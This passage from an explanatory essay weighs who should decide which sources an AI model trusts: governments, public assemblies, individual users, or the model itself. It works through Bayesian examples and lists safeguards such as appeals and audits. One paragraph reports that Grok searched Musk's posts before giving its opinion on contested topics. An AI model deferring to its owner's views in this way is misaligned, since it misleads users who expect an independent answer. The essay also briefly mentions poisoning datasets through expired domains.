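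Public control can also become control by whoever holds power. In China, the state decides which content is unlawful, and that includes criticism of the state. In the United States, a new president can change the definition of neutrality, and the dispute over NewsGuard shows that officials can pressure private raters without choosing any sources themselves. This seems to be the best reason not to let a government write the list of trusted sources.

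Supporters of public control can answer that the public could set the procedure and leave the choice of individual sources to people who don't answer to ministers. Many countries run public libraries this way, with elected bodies providing the money and librarians choosing the books. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. One resulting principle favoured balanced, objective information that reflects all sides. An assembly can agree on such a principle without deciding whether to trust the *Daily Mail*, though "all sides" would need limits on settled questions such as the shape of the Earth.

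### A separate list for every user

Users could choose for themselves. A Catholic, a union organiser and an investor may reasonably want different newspapers, and if each person chooses, no company or government decides for everyone. In 2025, Google introduced a modest version of this that lets people pick news outlets they want to see more often among its top stories.

Choosing sources can also mean choosing facts. Suppose Ana believes that newspaper A is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and newspaper B only 40%, while Ben believes the reverse. On a new question, A reports yes and B reports no. Both readers start with even odds and use the odds formula correctly:

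$$\text{Ana: } \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 13.5 \qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.074$$

After seeing the same two reports, Ana is 93% sure the answer is yes and Ben is 93% sure it is no. If they then use their conclusions to score the newspapers, Ana will conclude that B made another mistake and Ben will conclude that A did, so every new dispute makes the gap harder to close.

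Some evidence suggests that people would choose this way. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) recorded what participants saw and clicked during two American election seasons. The news sites participants chose to visit were more partisan, and more often unreliable, than the ones in their search results.

Shared checks can bring Ana's and Ben's estimates of newspaper B's accuracy closer together, provided that both accept the results. Suppose each holds their opinion about as firmly as if they had watched B answer ten questions, with nine right for Ben and four right for Ana. They then learn that B got 60 right out of 100 questions with verified answers, such as election counts and court verdicts. Ben's estimate falls from 90% to 69/110, or 63%, and Ana's rises from 40% to 64/110, or 58%. The gap shrinks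 from 50 percentage points to about 5, though each can still prefer a different newspaper for its choice of subjects. The record won't help if one of them thinks the officials who counted the votes were lying.

### Why the model can't start from nothing

The last proposal is that nobody should choose. A capable model could compare the evidence for each claim and ignore the reputation of whoever made it. This appeals to people who distrust the other candidates. It already works for mathematical proofs and largely works for computer code.

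OpenAI partly accepts a similar argument about rules for behaviour. It agrees that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects with objective measures of success, such as mathematics. But it argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values, and that people can't debate or revise rules nobody has written down. Choosing sources involves questions of fact, such as whether a newspaper reported the right election result, and questions that depend partly on values, such as how much risk of error to accept in medical advice.

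The deeper objection is that identifying honest sources from their reports requires some outside assumption. A model always has such assumptions, because its developers chose its training text and which answers to reward. Letting the model decide which sources to trust therefore leaves those choices in place without anyone having to defend them.

In July 2025, users noticed that the newest version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on controversial subjects. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had therefore looked up what its company or Musk might have said. xAI said nobody had told the model to use Musk as an authority, and then changed its instructions.

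A defender of this approach could accept that the model needs a starting point and try to make it as small and uncontroversial as possible. It could be a set of verified answers for scoring sources, instead of a list of approved institutions. People who disagree about newspapers may still agree on yesterday's temperature or the final score of a match. Such a set is better than a hidden starting point, but someone has to choose the questions, and sources that are accurate about football may not be accurate about vaccines.

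### Safeguards that work whoever decides

Experts, the public and users could each make part of the decision. For example, an assembly could set the rules, specialists could apply them to medical sources, and users could choose among the sources that passed. Any such arrangement will lead to mistakes, so it also matters how easily other people can find and correct them.

| Safeguard | What it helps people find | Main weakness |
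|---|---|---|
| Published list of sources | Surprising inclusions and omissions | Attackers learn which sites to target |
| Published reasons | Decisions based on poor or irrelevant grounds | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Appeal | Mistakes about a particular source, or a source that has improved | Large organisations can afford more appeals |
| Several independent trusted cores | Errors made by one group | Errors that the groups share |
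| Regular tests against verified data | Sources that have become less accurate | Many claims can't be verified |

A list of sources can mislead if it doesn't give reasons. Reuters is missing from the Common Pile because it reserves its copyright, but someone who saw only the list of news sites might think the dataset's makers considered Reuters less reliable than Tasnim. A list should also show how often the developer repeated each source. Attackers are a real danger, since Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply someone could buy expired domains that datasets still used. But hashes reduce that danger, so developers have defences other than secrecy.

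Appeals work best when the person who hears them didn't make the original decision. Wikipedia asks an uninvolved editor to close major discussions for this reason. A commercial developer could use an outside panel, but the panel would achieve little without access to the training data or the power to make the company reconsider. A successful appeal would also be slow to change a trained model, which may keep a source's influence until its developer trains a new one.

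Several trusted cores help only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose three groups each vet sources separately, and each has a 10% chance of approving a bad source and a 10% chance of rejecting a good one. Two ways of combining their verdicts give different results:

- If a source needs approval from two of the three, both kinds of error fall to 2.8%.
- If it needs approval from all three, only 0.1% of bad sources get through, but the groups reject 27.1% of good ones.

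If all three groups copy the same ratings, both kinds of error stay at 10% under either rule. Before paying for a second core, a developer should find out where that core's ratings come from. When independent cores disagree, the system can tell the user, or the developer can have a person review the source.

Regular tests are the only one of these safeguards that measures accuracy directly. Suppose a newspaper has been right in 95% of its checkable statements. Every year, an independent group checks a random 100 of them and reviews the paper's status if it finds ten or more errors. If the paper's accuracy hasn't changed, it has about a 3% chance of an unnecessary review. If its accuracy has fallen to 85%, the test will catch the decline about 94% of the time. But if the paper is accurate except for one deliberate lie in every thousand statements, the sample has only about a 10% chance of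 including a lie. Testers can improve those odds by checking more statements on subjects where somebody would gain from a lie, such as medicines, elections and wars. They should keep the questions secret until the test is over, so that no source can prepare for them.
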